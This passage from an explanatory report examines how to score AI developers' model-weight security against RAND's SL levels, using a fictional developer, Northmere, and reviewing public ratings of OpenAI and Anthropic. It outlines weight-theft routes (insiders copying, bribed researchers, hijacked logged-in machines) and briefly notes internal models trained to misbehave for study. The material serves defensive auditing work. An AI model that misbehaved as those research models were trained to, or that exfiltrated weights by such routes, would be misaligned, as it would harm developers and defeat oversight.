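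ASD does give its assessors something that RAND's benchmarks lack, which is a scale for the quality of evidence. For an SL3 control such as two-person approval of code changes, the four grades would work like this:

- **Poor:** the developer has a policy that requires two approvers, or an employee says that it does.
- **Fair:** the developer sends a screenshot of the setting.
- **Good:** the auditor looks at the setting in the live system.
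- **Excellent:** the auditor tries to push through a change with one approver, and the system refuses.

An auditor could print one of these grades beside each control. Two developers might both be found to have "all SL3 controls in place", one based on policies and the other based on trials, and readers could tell them apart by their grades.

The Australian results also show that a level depends on the current list of requirements. The share of federal government bodies that reported Level Two or better in all eight strategies fell from 25 percent in 2023 to 15 percent in 2024. ASD had tightened the requirements in November 2023, so a body could drop a level without changing anything on its network.

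### FIPS 140-3 and the edge of a certificate

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for the "validated" encryption that earns full points under CMMC. It has four levels for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, devices or software that perform encryption and store the keys. At Level 2, for example, a physical module must show signs if someone has tampered with it, and at Level 3 it must also respond to some attempts to open it. The level applies only to what is inside the module's defined boundary.

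Buyers can easily miss that boundary. In January 2010, the German security company SySS showed how to open encrypted USB drives sold by Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim, which had Level 2 certificates under the previous version of the standard. The drives encrypted their contents properly, but a program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive the same unlocking code every time. SySS wrote a tool that sent the code without a correct password. NIST replied that the fault appeared to lie in the program, not in the module it had certified. That was accurate, but the data on a lost drive could still be read without the password.

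A developer could make the same mistake with model weights. Suppose it keeps the encryption key in a Level 3 module, but any of 200 engineers can use the module to decrypt the weights. The certificate remains valid even though a thief could decrypt the weights with just one engineer's account. An auditor who reads "Our weights have FIPS 140-3 Level 3 encryption" learns about the module that holds the key, but has to test the systems around the module to find out who can use the key.

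### Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

None of the CMMC figures show whether contractors with high scores lose less information. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has better evidence on that question. It requires five basic kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access and protection against malicious software. Organisations can get the standard certificate by answering a questionnaire that an assessor reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests their systems.

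In 2015, Such, Vidler and colleagues at Lancaster University took 200 known software flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet with readily available tools, and worked out whether the five controls would prevent each attack on networks like those of small companies. The controls fully or partly prevented nearly all the attacks. Because the researchers applied the controls themselves, the result can't be due to careful companies choosing to get certified. But the result holds only if companies implement the controls properly, and it covers only the kind of attack that the scheme is meant to prevent.

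The UK government's most quoted figure on Cyber Essentials is that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. The controls may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. Companies that seek a certificate are likely to have cared more about security beforehand, and they may differ in size and type of business.

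Suppose, as an invented example, that careful companies make an insurance claim in 1 percent of years, careless ones make one in 10 percent, and certification has no effect on either. If 90 percent of certified companies are careful, they average claims in 1.9 percent of years. If only 30 percent of uncertified companies are careful, they average 7.3 percent. Certified companies would then make 74 percent fewer claims solely because more of them are careful.

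Selection alone could not produce a 92 percent difference in this example, because even comparing only careful companies with only careless ones gives a difference of only 90 percent. The controls may well explain part of the real figure, but without the claim rates of similar companies nobody can say how much. The scheme also gives free insurance to smaller UK organisations that certify their whole business. If the comparison includes them, some may have made no claim because they forgot they were insured.

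St. James's Place, a British wealth management company, made Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory for the advice firms in its network and reported about 80 percent fewer security incidents afterwards. The firms did not volunteer, so their earlier attitude to security can't explain the fall. However, there was no similar group without the requirement, and other security improvements over the same period could account for some of the fall.

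Surveys of breaches can mislead in the opposite direction, by making security controls appear to cause breaches. In the UK government's 2025 survey, 43 percent of all businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 74 percent of large ones. Large businesses usually have more controls, but they also attract more attacks and notice more of them.

A large buyer could test more reliably whether certification reduces breaches by requiring it of suppliers in two waves and choosing the first wave at random. If 5 percent of uncertified suppliers have a serious breach each year and certification halves that rate, the buyer would need about 900 suppliers in each wave for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

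All of this evidence concerns common criminals, who use known methods and move on if a target is too much trouble. It suggests that basic controls like those at SL1 and SL2 prevent many ordinary attacks. It doesn't apply to a state that wants one particular company's model, because such an attacker won't switch to an easier target and can look for flaws that no update has fixed. No one can collect the same statistics for the higher RAND levels, because only a handful of companies hold the most capable models and they may never discover a theft by a state. A count of known thefts could stay at zero whether or not the controls worked.

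## Scoring a level that is only partly met

Most developers that have every control on one list will also have some from higher lists, often much of the next list and a few items from further up. RAND gives no formula for scoring a level that is partly met, but two features of its scheme limit how an auditor can score it. First, each benchmark from SL2 upwards requires every control on the lower lists. Second, RAND says that investment against one category of attack "does not compensate for gaps" in another, because different kinds of attack can each be a complete path to the weights. Its example is a company with otherwise comprehensive security that keeps an additional, less secure copy of the weights.

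### A developer with one weak copy

Northmere is a fictional developer with that problem. It trains a one-terabyte model in its own data centre and keeps copies in four environments: training, research, internal use and public service. It meets all 26 controls RAND's tables list for SL1 and all 40 they add for SL2.

The SL3 table adds another 40. One of them, a dedicated cloud network, does not apply because Northmere uses no cloud provider. The other 39 look like this:

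| State | Number | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| In place for every copy | 32 | Among them guarded data centres, an insider threat programme, an elite red team and frequent software updates |
| In place except in research | 6 | Dedicated devices for weights; an interface that hinders copying; minimal code with access to weights; no way around the monitoring; strict limits on access; two independent security layers |
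| Missing | 1 | Honeypots |

The research copy still meets SL2. It sits on an encrypted server, and users need a hardware key to log in. But 60 researchers can read the weights directly, and any of them could copy the whole file. Northmere watches for unusual transfers, but researchers move the full model several times a day, so one more copy would look normal.

According to *Security*, a presentation on protecting data centres and model weights, AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fail SL2.

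Northmere also has three of the 41 controls that RAND adds at SL4, all at its training site. These are a hardware limit on outgoing data, software that keeps trying to send data out as a test, and a 24-hour wait before anyone can change the code that handles the weights.

### All or nothing

The strictest rule gives a developer the highest level at which it has every control, at that level and below. Let B₁ to B₅ be the sets of controls that the five benchmarks add, and let m(i) be 1 if control i is in place for every copy and 0 if it isn't. Then:

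L = the highest k for which m(i) = 1 for every control i in B₁ to Bₖ

If a level counts only when a developer meets every requirement in it, Northmere scores SL2. This rule follows RAND's text most closely, and Australia's Essential Eight uses a similar one for an organisation's overall level. Doing more elsewhere can't make up for a gap, so a developer can raise its score only by meeting the rest of the next level's requirements.

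The rule treats all gaps alike, though. If Northmere deleted the research copy, it would still score SL2 because it has no honeypots, a control of disputed value. A developer that had none of the SL3 controls would get the same score.

Because a single control can decide the result, developers have a strong incentive to argue about what counts. Northmere might say that its research copy is a different model because it stores each weight in 4 bits. RAND notes that 4-bit versions perform decently, so the auditor should count it as a copy of the model.

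### A weighted percentage

A percentage gives credit for each control:

P = 100 × Σ w(i) × m(i) ÷ Σ w(i)

The sums cover all the controls that apply at one level, w(i) is the importance of control i, and m(i) can now take values between 0 and 1. If all controls have equal weight and the six that are missing only in research get half credit, Northmere scores (32 + 3) ÷ 39, or 90 percent of SL3.

That figure depends heavily on the half credit, which is arbitrary:

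| Credit for the six controls missing only in research | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Half | 90% |
| Three quarters, because they cover three of four environments | 94% |
| Full, because the auditor looked only at the other three | 97% |

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building scores such as country rankings, warns that grades like "partly achieved" discard a lot of information. Northmere, for example, would get half credit whether its interface left out a full copy of the model or a single test machine.

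The weights are just as arbitrary, because RAND doesn't rank its controls. If every entry counts equally, the score depends on how RAND divided its list. Monitoring has five entries, while access control has one, which covers limits on the number of people with access, approval by two people and security reviews. An auditor could instead give each of the table's eight categories an equal share. Honeypots are the only entry in their category, so they would count for an eighth of the total, and Northmere's score would fall from 90 to 79 percent.

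Better scoring weights would not solve the main problem. In a weighted sum, the ratio between two weights determines how much of one measure makes up for the absence of another. If a secure interface has a weight of 5 and a training course has a weight of 1, five courses make up for a missing interface. Raising the interface's weight to 20 only increases the number of courses needed to 20. RAND's scheme rules out such substitutions, and CMMC limits them with its separate condition on serious gaps.

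A percentage also encourages developers to start with the easiest measures. With half credit, Northmere would gain 2.6 points by placing a few decoy files, but only 1.3 points by rebuilding the interface its researchers use.

### A profile

An auditor can avoid adding unlike things together by giving each category of control its own level. The level for category c is the highest k at which the developer has every control in that category, from SL1 up to SLk. IEC 62443's vectors work in much the same way. Northmere's profile, using the categories in RAND's SL3 table, is:

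| Category | Level |
|---|---|
| Weight security | 2 (3 outside research) |
| AI model resilience | 3 |
| Network and other sensitive assets | 3 |
| Personnel security | 3 |
| Assurance and testing | 3 |
| Threat detection and response | Below 3 |
| Security team capacity | 3 |
| Other organisational policies | 2 |

This shows readers where Northmere is weak, and Northmere can raise a row's score only by fixing something in that row. The note about research is essential because without it, readers would know that weight security is at SL2 but not that one environment is the cause.

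The rule gives odd results if applied mechanically where RAND's tables have no entry. Honeypots are the only control RAND lists under threat detection at any level, so Northmere could go from below SL3 to SL5 in that row by placing some decoys. The auditor should cap each row at the highest level for which RAND lists a control.

Developers can also make a weak category harder to notice by splitting the strong categories into smaller ones. One low score among eight stands out more than one among 30, especially if the reader averages the scores.

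The more basic limitation is that these categories group defences without showing whether a thief has a path through them. The profile has three rows below SL3, but a reader can't tell from it that the gap in weight security could be enough for a theft while the missing honeypots could not.

### Open routes

A route is a chain of steps from an attacker's starting point to a full copy of the weights. It is open if no control the auditor has tested would reliably interrupt it. Under a route-based rule, the score is the highest k for which the auditor knows of no open route for any attacker in classes OC1 to OCk.

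RAND considers 29 of its 38 attack vectors feasible for an OC3 attacker. For each of these, the auditor can ask what would stop the attacker from using it against each copy of the weights. A criminal group that bribes a researcher gets the whole file if it targets Northmere's research copy, but if it targets the public service, it gets access only to functions that reveal very little about the weights.

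Three routes to that copy are open at OC3:

- A researcher copies the weights.
- A criminal group pays a researcher to copy them.
- A criminal group takes over a researcher's computer after the researcher has logged in with a hardware key.

Suppose that every test attack on the scale of an OC2 operation failed. Northmere then scores SL2, as it does under the all-or-nothing rule, but the auditor can now explain why. When the score depends on these tests, the developer gains most by closing the routes that an attacker would choose.

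Checking for open routes also requires the most judgement. An auditor might overlook a route, or wrongly count one as closed because of a control that wouldn't hold. The list of attack vectors may be incomplete, so the best possible result is "no known open route". A developer can still turn the findings back into an average by announcing that it has closed 28 of 29 vectors, or 97 percent.

### Why averages fail

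Suppose that an attacker has nine independent routes to the weights, one for each of RAND's categories of attack, and that each has a 2 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds if the attacker tries them all is:

1 − 0.98⁹ = 17 percent

If one route becomes much easier, with a 60 percent chance of success, the total is:

1 − 0.40 × 0.98⁸ = 66 percent

Eight of the nine routes are as secure as before. The average chance of success per route has risen only from 2 to 8 percent, so a score based on the average would still show 92 percent protection.

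The 60 percent figure is invented, and is at the top of the range that RAND's experts gave for OC3 attackers exploiting a less secure copy. Their scores assume only SL1 protection, so the true figure for Northmere could be much lower. The table shows how much the result depends on this figure.

| Weakest route | Each of the other eight | Average | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 17% |
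| 20% | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| 40% | 2% | 6% | 49% |
| 60% | 2% | 8% | 66% |
| 60% | 1% | 8% | 63% |
| 60% | 0% | 7% | 60% |

The last two rows matter most for a security budget. Bringing the weakest route back to 2 percent lowers the total risk by 49 percentage points, while halving the risk on the other eight routes lowers it by three and closing all eight lowers it by six.

Real routes are rarely independent, but that changes little here. However the routes are related, the chance that at least one succeeds is at least the chance for the easiest route and at most the sum of the chances for all nine. In this case, those limits are 60 and 76 percent.

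The four rules also respond differently to improvements. This table compares two things that Northmere could do next, with half credit in the percentage column:

| Change | All or nothing | Percentage of SL3 | Profile rows below SL3 | Known open routes at OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SL2 | 90% | 3 | 3 |
| Place decoys | SL2 | 92% | 2 | 3 |
| Delete the research copy and give researchers a secure interface | SL2 | 97% | 1 | 0 |

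Only the route-based rule clearly separates the change that would stop a thief from the one that would not. But the all-or-nothing rule is easier for a second auditor to repeat, because it requires fewer judgements about attackers. An auditor should therefore report the all-or-nothing level and the routes still open to a thief, and use the profile to show where the remaining gaps are. The percentage is suitable only for tracking a developer's progress through the list.

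### Substitutes and plans

All four rules depend on what the auditor counts as "in place". Under a literal reading of RAND's SL1 benchmark, a developer should keep its weights mainly with a standard cloud provider, in a data centre with guards. Northmere has its own data centre, so a strict auditor could rate it below SL1. That rating would make little sense, because the requirement is meant to keep strangers away from the servers, and Northmere's guards do that.

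The guarded building is a compensating control, a different measure that does the same job. RAND leaves room for these. It asks for the measures in NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent", for example, and lets a security team approve its own ways of making weights hard to copy. An auditor should accept a substitute only if it meets four conditions:

- It addresses the same attack by the same class of attacker, for every copy that the original control would cover.
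- The benchmark doesn't already require it.
- It would not fail for the same reason as another control that the developer relies on.
- It passes a test at least as demanding as the one for the original.

Northmere might offer its frequent searches for signs of intruders in place of honeypots. The auditor should refuse, because SL3 already requires those searches and Northmere would be counting them twice.

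A developer might use motion sensors instead of hourly patrols to find people hiding in its data centre. The auditor could have a tester hide there 20 times, at different hours and in different places. If the sensors find the tester every time, the auditor can mark the control as "met by a substitute" and describe the sensors. The auditor should also cut the power once to check that the sensors and the door locks don't fail together.

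An auditor should give a planned control no credit until it works. Otherwise a developer could raise its score by announcing more plans. If Northmere intends to give its researchers a secure interface in March, a thief could still copy the model weights in January. The auditor can list the plan separately, with its date, its budget and the person responsible.

RAND listed the measures in CMMC Level 3 for future use. They now exist, so an auditor should test for them like any other control.

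### Controls that cover only some copies

When a control protects some copies of a model but not others, the auditor should score it by the least protected copy, because a thief can choose which copy to attack. Partial credit for protecting three of four copies would make sense only if the thief picked a copy at random.

Even so, not every control has to cover the whole company. Thiergart and colleagues' design for SL5 applies the strictest rules inside "weight enclaves", isolated areas for all the systems that need direct access to the weights, including those for studying a model's inner workings. Other research takes place outside the enclaves, under looser rules, where no protected weights are kept. Northmere could use the same division, but it would have to remove the full copy of the weights that it keeps in the area with looser rules.

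A developer may also have good reason to protect different assets to different levels. If Northmere had an older, much less capable model, the auditor could score that model separately. But in the scheme by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, each level for protecting research ideas includes the weight controls of the same level, partly because stolen weights can reveal how a developer built its model. Northmere therefore can't claim level 3 for its ideas while its weights are at SL2.

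### Controls that do not apply or that nobody could check

A control doesn't apply if the thing it protects doesn't exist. Northmere has no cloud network, so the auditor can leave out the control for securing one. If a developer skips a control because it is expensive or seems pointless, the control still applies and counts as a gap. The auditor should write down the reason for every exclusion, because each one shortens the list of controls and raises the percentage met.

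Controls that the auditor could not check are a separate problem. Suppose Northmere refuses to show the evidence for four of its 32 complete controls, and the auditor gives no partial credit. The auditor could drop those four from the list and report 28 out of 35, or 80 percent. But the true score could be as low as 72 percent, if all four are missing, or as high as 82 percent, if they are all in place.

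Statisticians face the same problem with missing data. According to the OECD handbook, dropping incomplete cases gives an unbiased result only if the dropped cases are a random sample of the whole. A developer that chooses what to withhold is unlikely to choose at random, and may well hide its weakest controls. The auditor should therefore report the range of 72 to 82 percent and treat the four controls as unconfirmed when deciding on a level.

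### Controls from higher levels

Northmere's three SL4 controls don't move it closer to SL3. Its hardware limit on outgoing data protects the training site, but the research copy is outside that site. The auditor should list such controls separately and not count them towards a lower level.

An exception is a higher-level control that serves the same purpose as a missing one. If the research server were behind the same hardware limit, a researcher with direct access to the weights could not send the whole file out over the network. The limit could count as a compensating control for the missing interface if it met the four conditions. The auditor would still have to check whether a researcher could carry the file out on a disc.

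A developer may have good reason to adopt some higher-level controls before finishing a lower level. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply. But it advises developers that need to climb several levels within a few years to start early on whatever takes longest. Thiergart and colleagues likewise start with special buildings and hardware for SL5. A company that follows both sources might have a shielded data centre years before it completes the SL3 list. Its score would rightly stay low until then, because the building doesn't stop a researcher from copying a file kept elsewhere.

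### Outsiders and insiders at SL3

The auditor should award SL3 only if the developer passes separate tests of its defenses against criminal groups and against insiders. Averaging the two results would hide the weaker one.

The two threats also overlap. If any of Northmere's 60 researchers can copy the weights, a criminal group needs to recruit only one of them, so weak protection against insiders also weakens protection against outsiders. Similarly, RAND says that controls against insiders also help against attackers who pose as insiders or take over their devices.

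A developer with weak defenses against insiders can still have stronger defenses against outsiders. These would make some criminal groups give up, because recruiting an employee takes time and risks exposure. But the auditor should describe this result as "stops criminal groups that have no inside help", which is a narrower claim than "stops criminal groups".

To support even that claim, the auditor needs a test in which outsiders try to take over a researcher's computer. Northmere would fail it, because anyone who controls a logged-in machine can access its research copy. So Northmere can't claim to meet either half of SL3, although it has most of the controls.

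### The case for and against fractions

Northmere could call itself "SL2.9", meaning SL2 plus 90 percent of SL3. Adding its three SL4 controls, at 1/41 of a level each, would bring the score to 2.97, which Northmere could round up to 3.

The best argument for fractional scores is that whole levels hide progress. A developer might spend two years going from five SL3 controls to 35 and remain at SL2 throughout. Its managers need to know whether their spending is achieving anything, and a government may want to distinguish a company that has barely started from one that has nearly finished. If only complete levels count, a developer that can't reach the next one soon has less reason to pay for the controls it could add now.

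Labels that fall between levels are already in use, such as Google's "SL2+" and the rating of OpenAI and Anthropic as "at or just below level three" in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). The qualification is easily lost. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports only that both companies were below level three.

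A decimal score misleadingly looks like a measurement of resistance to attack. The budget ceiling rises from $10,000 at OC2 to $1 million at OC3. A reader who takes 2.9 to mean nine tenths of the way between them on a logarithmic scale would conclude that Northmere can withstand an operation costing about $630,000. Nobody has tested that, and one dishonest researcher could take the weights at almost no cost.

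Fractions can also direct spending badly, since Northmere would raise its score more by adding decoys than by building a secure interface. The argument about progress is sound, but a count of controls can show progress without a decimal security level. Northmere's managers can track "32 of 39 SL3 controls in place for every copy" from month to month. Outsiders should see that count only alongside the security level and the routes to theft that remain open: "SL2; any of 60 researchers, or anyone who takes over one of their computers, can copy the full model."

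## How AI companies have been rated on the scale so far

The best-known rating on RAND's scale puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It comes from unpublished security reviews that a newspaper reported in December 2026. The other public ratings are experts' estimates and scorecards that use their own scales. None of these ratings comes with a full list of the controls the rater checked.

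### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. The reported security level came from two unnamed people. Faisal describes them as familiar with the matter, while Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, says they knew the results. Neither writer says whether they took part in the reviews. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither RAND nor OpenAI appears to have commented publicly on the ratings by 6 December.

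Some retellings change the level. Mehta puts both companies "below" Level 3 in the summary under the headline but "at or below" it in the article. Without the word "just", "at or below" would include a company at SL1. Two days after the original report, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) still gave the narrower range of level three or slightly below.

Even the narrower version could mean that one company is at SL3 and the other below it, that both are borderline, or that the two sources disagree. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a company "just below SL3" is at SL2, even if it lacks only one SL3 control.

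Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has studied how both companies handle security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". This contradicts the "at" in the two unnamed people's estimate of "at or just below", unless they meant that a company roughly meets the level. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, gave no level but said the companies could do much more and should have to.

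The warning about state hackers adds less to the rating than the headlines suggest, because SL3 covers criminal groups and insiders. A state could still steal the weights of a company that fully meets SL3. Anthropic had already conceded in August that its safeguards did not cover state attackers with new zero-day chains.

Faisal's explanation of level 3 leaves out insiders, so readers wouldn't know that the company may have fallen short because it was poorly protected against its own researchers. Faisal also says the scale covers tampering, but RAND's levels don't.

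The reported rating lacks most of the six parts of a security claim. It applies to two whole companies, and readers can't tell from the coverage which models and environments the reviewers considered, when they did the work, or whether they used the definition of SL3 or the benchmark.

### Who did the reviews

Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times described the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. EconoTimes attributes the standards to RAND, but not the reviews. ynet, retelling the Financial Times story, describes the assessments as carried out at the two companies, which could imply access. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but its account is better evidence on this point because it knows whether it let reviewers into its systems.

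Anthropic's reply leaves open whether the reviewers interviewed staff or read confidential documents, which they could have done without access to internal systems. The reply also concerns only Anthropic, and the coverage does not describe what the reviewers saw at OpenAI, so the two companies may have received the same rating on quite different evidence.

### Earlier estimates

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs the research group Palisade, gave one of the first public estimates in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). His "informed guess" was that most AI labs were between SL2 and SL3. He said they were fairly secure against opportunists, but not fully secure against well-resourced groups without state backing.

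Ladish rated the labs against the definitions of the levels. RAND had not yet published its full report, so he could not have gone through the final SL3 benchmark. An automatic summary on the forum that hosts the talk leaves out the hedge and states that most labs "are only at Security Level 2-3".

In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 Standard, estimated in *Security* that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and "getting solidly to SL3". Thiergart thought the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, while others seemed much less secure. The word "finishing" suggests progress through a list of controls, but Thiergart did not specify one. Thiergart had regular contact with AI companies through the task force, and some of what they said may have been confidential. Thiergart presented the estimate as personal and noted that nobody had stated it publicly.

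Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the levels, rated companies' published security plans. While version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was current, Nevo gave a rating of SL2 to its plan for models that could help cause mass casualties. Nevo did not assign a level to OpenAI's commitments for comparable models because he found no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes in them. An auditor could repeat this exercise from the documents alone, but it would not measure a company's current security.

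The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) describes the security of leading AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. A footnote credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, a list of permitted software, and with progress towards another, a limit on outgoing data. Anthropic enforces that limit in the network, but SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware. The evidence for both is Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

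That report also excludes insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights. The essay defines SL3 as stopping "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", but it doesn't explain how a company that makes this exclusion can be rated as equivalent to SL3. The rating is reasonable as a rough description of how many controls the companies have, but it goes further than Anthropic's own claim about attackers.

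The essay also draws attention to models that companies use only internally. Some have no safeguards, and researchers have trained others to behave badly in order to study them. A thief who took one of these would not need to remove safeguards before misusing it. A single rating for a whole company doesn't show whether these models have the same protection as the public ones.

### Scorecards

Public scorecards compare more companies, but they mostly measure something other than a RAND level. An August 2025 study comes closest to scoring weight security. It rated 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House, and the online reference page *Lab Behavior & Industry* reproduces its results. On weight security, the companies averaged 17 percent, compared with 53 percent across all the commitments. Anthropic scored highest on weight security, with 75 percent, and 11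 of the 16 scored zero.

The study scored companies on what they had disclosed, so a company may have scored zero because it disclosed nothing or because its security was weak. The zeros also account for most of the low average. Sixteen companies averaging 17 percent have a combined score of about 272 percentage points. If Anthropic scored 75 percent, the other four companies with scores above zero averaged about 49 percent.

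The group includes Adobe, Salesforce and IBM as well as the developers of the most capable models. A zero matters much less for a company if a thief could easily get comparable models elsewhere than it does for OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's 75 percent can't be converted to a RAND level, because it reflects how well Anthropic documented a commitment, not how many SL3 controls it had.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings of risk management grade companies' overall approach to safety or risk, so a company can gain marks for good governance practices that do nothing to protect its weights. An auditor can use these scorecards to find relevant documents, but shouldn't translate a grade into a security level.

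Other reviewers judge how much security a company needs. For example, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* argues that SL3 is appropriate for current models because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. This argument doesn't establish whether any company has reached SL3.

### The ratings side by side

| Rater | Date | Evidence and access | Definition or benchmark | Result |
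|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish | February 2024 | Former job at Anthropic; conversations in the field | Definition | Most labs between SL2 and SL3 |
| Thiergart, in *Security* | May 2025 | Contact with companies | Not stated | Most finishing SL2 and reaching SL3 |
| Nevo | 2025 | Published policies | Definition | Google's plan at SL2; no level for OpenAI's |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | 2026 | Public documents and incidents | Definition, with a few listed controls | Broadly equivalent to SL3 |
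| Reviews in the Financial Times | Reported December 2026 | No internal access, according to Anthropic | Not stated | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |
| Rosen | December 2026 | Study of both companies' practices | Not stated | Neither fully at SL3 |

The raters also differ in how they describe a company that meets only part of a level. Ladish gives a range, and Thiergart describes movement from one level to the next. "Broadly equivalent" rounds to the nearest level, while Rosen's "not even fully" suggests a stricter standard. All of these phrases could describe Northmere, the fictional developer with 32 of 39 applicable SL3 controls in place for every copy of its weights, or a company with half as many in place.

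The agreement between raters is less impressive than it seems, because "between SL2 and SL3" describes any company that meets all of SL2's requirements but not all of SL3's. Raters could all use that phrase and still disagree about whether a criminal group would succeed in stealing the weights.

It also makes it hard to tell whether security has improved. The estimates from February 2024 and December 2026 look almost the same, but the first covers most labs and the second covers two companies. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team was two part-time people in 2022. By early 2024 it had a few dozen, and the company planned to double it. SL3 requires so much more than SL2 that a company can improve a great deal without reaching it. Earlier estimates may also have influenced the raters.

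### How independent the raters are

If several people reach the same conclusion from separate evidence, their agreement counts for much more than one opinion. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is below SL3. Each rater has an 80 percent chance of rating the company below SL3 if it is, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. One rating of below SL3 raises the auditor's estimate to 67 percent, and five independent ones raise it to 97 percent. But if all five raters are repeating a judgement from one document, the estimate should stay at 67 percent.

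The raters are only partly independent. Much of their evidence comes from the same public material, such as the twelve safety policies in METR's comparison and Anthropic's risk reports. Some of them also have ties to one another or to the companies. Ladish credits conversations with Nevo and Lahav, two of RAND's authors, as a strong influence. Thiergart's task force includes security staff from AI companies.

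Because of these connections, a journalist shouldn't count RAND, Nevo, Thiergart and Ladish as four separate confirmations. The estimates could still be right, since people who know a company's security staff may learn things that its publications omit. The reviews behind the Financial Times report could add more independent evidence if the reviewers gathered their own information, but the public accounts don't describe their methods.

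Anthropic's August admission is separate, strong evidence that the company can't reliably stop a capable state, but it confirms only that part of the rating. It doesn't establish how many of the 40 SL3 controls Anthropic has.

### What outsiders can see

An outside rater can read a developer's promises, see which attackers they exclude and sometimes check simple facts. For example, the minimum size of a security team at SL3 depends on the company's headcount. Thirty-six security staff would be enough at a company of 500, where the minimum is 25, but not at one of 1,000, where it is 50. Staff profiles and job advertisements might be enough to show whether a company meets the minimum.

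Some security incidents also become public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system and the accidental publication of source code for Anthropic's Claude Code in 2026. It calls Anthropic's recent lapses evidence of a low baseline. None of these incidents involved a reported theft of weights, and neither did the break-in at OpenAI by researchers from the small firm Hacktron, which CBS News covered in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

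An auditor should investigate whether the weaknesses behind reported incidents could also give an attacker access to the weights. But the number of incidents is a poor way to rank companies, because a company that detects and discloses intrusions will have a longer public record than one that misses them.

Outsiders can see much less of what decides an SL3 rating. They usually don't know how many complete copies of the weights exist, how many people can read them directly or how fast data can leave the servers. They also rarely learn how far a red team got. An outsider might find out about Northmere's guarded data centre, insider programme and large security team, but never learn about the research copy that any of 60 people can take.

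### What internal access could change

Anthropic's objection therefore deserves weight. Without access to its systems, reviewers could not have watched the second-approver rule being applied or tested whether data can get past the bandwidth limit. Even with screenshots from Anthropic, the reviewers' evidence for these controls would rate no better than "fair" on the scale that Australia's ASD uses.

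Inside access might well raise the rating. A reviewer who relied on Anthropic's public list of ten notable controls could wrongly count others, such as decoy weights, as missing. Outside reviewers might also be unable to see a measure that substitutes for a missing control.

Access could also lower the rating. A reviewer might find a forgotten copy of the weights, or learn from the redacted caveats in the August report that some controls have serious exceptions. Inspectors in the CMMC programme often found worse security than contractors had reported in their self-scores. An outside rating may also be too high if the rater relies on the company's public statements. The lack of access makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low.

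Suppose an outsider can confirm 15 of the 39 SL3 controls that apply, knows that two are missing and can't tell whether the other 22 are in place. The company could have between 38 and 95 percent of the controls. A week of inspection might narrow that range to a few percentage points, but the company would still fall short of SL3 under the all-or-nothing rule unless the reviewer also found adequate substitutes for the two missing controls.

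It is therefore easier for an outsider to show that a company is below SL3 than that it has reached SL3. One well-documented gap is enough to show that it falls short, but showing that it has reached the level requires evidence about every control and every copy of the weights. Anthropic's objection casts more doubt on the "at" in the reported rating than on the "just below".

Anthropic's exclusions support a rating below SL3, because it doesn't claim to stop the insiders SL3 covers. Its actual protection could still be better than it claims. The best way to find out would be to give testers a researcher's credentials and see whether they can copy a file of dummy weights. If they tried the methods a real insider would use and repeatedly failed, Anthropic would have a good case that the public evidence understates its security.

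It is harder for outsiders to make the same argument for or against OpenAI because, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes, the company has published less detail about its controls. The claim that OpenAI falls short of SL3 therefore depends more on Rosen's judgement and on reviews that the public can't read.

Giving reviewers full access would not settle the whole dispute. Two reviewers could still disagree about whether a company that meets nine tenths of the benchmark is "at" SL3, because RAND has no rule for such cases. They also could not learn from an inspection how many employees would accept a bribe. Even a confirmed SL3 rating would not remove the concern about China. Rosen thinks the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, strengthen their supply chains and restrict employees' access to address that concern, which would slow development somewhat.

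Even reviewers who get access may not be free to report what they find. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. The companies have a legitimate reason to keep some findings private, since a detailed account of a weakness would help a thief. But if a company can also withhold an unfavourable rating, published ratings will tend to be favourable, even if every reviewer is honest.

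## How long a rating stays valid

A developer can fall below a security level without changing anything, because RAND defined its attacker classes by their resources and AI changes what attackers can do with those resources. OC3, the class that SL3 should stop, includes teams of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. Ten people with 2026 AI models can do more in that time than ten people could in 2024. A developer therefore needs better security to meet the same SL3 definition.

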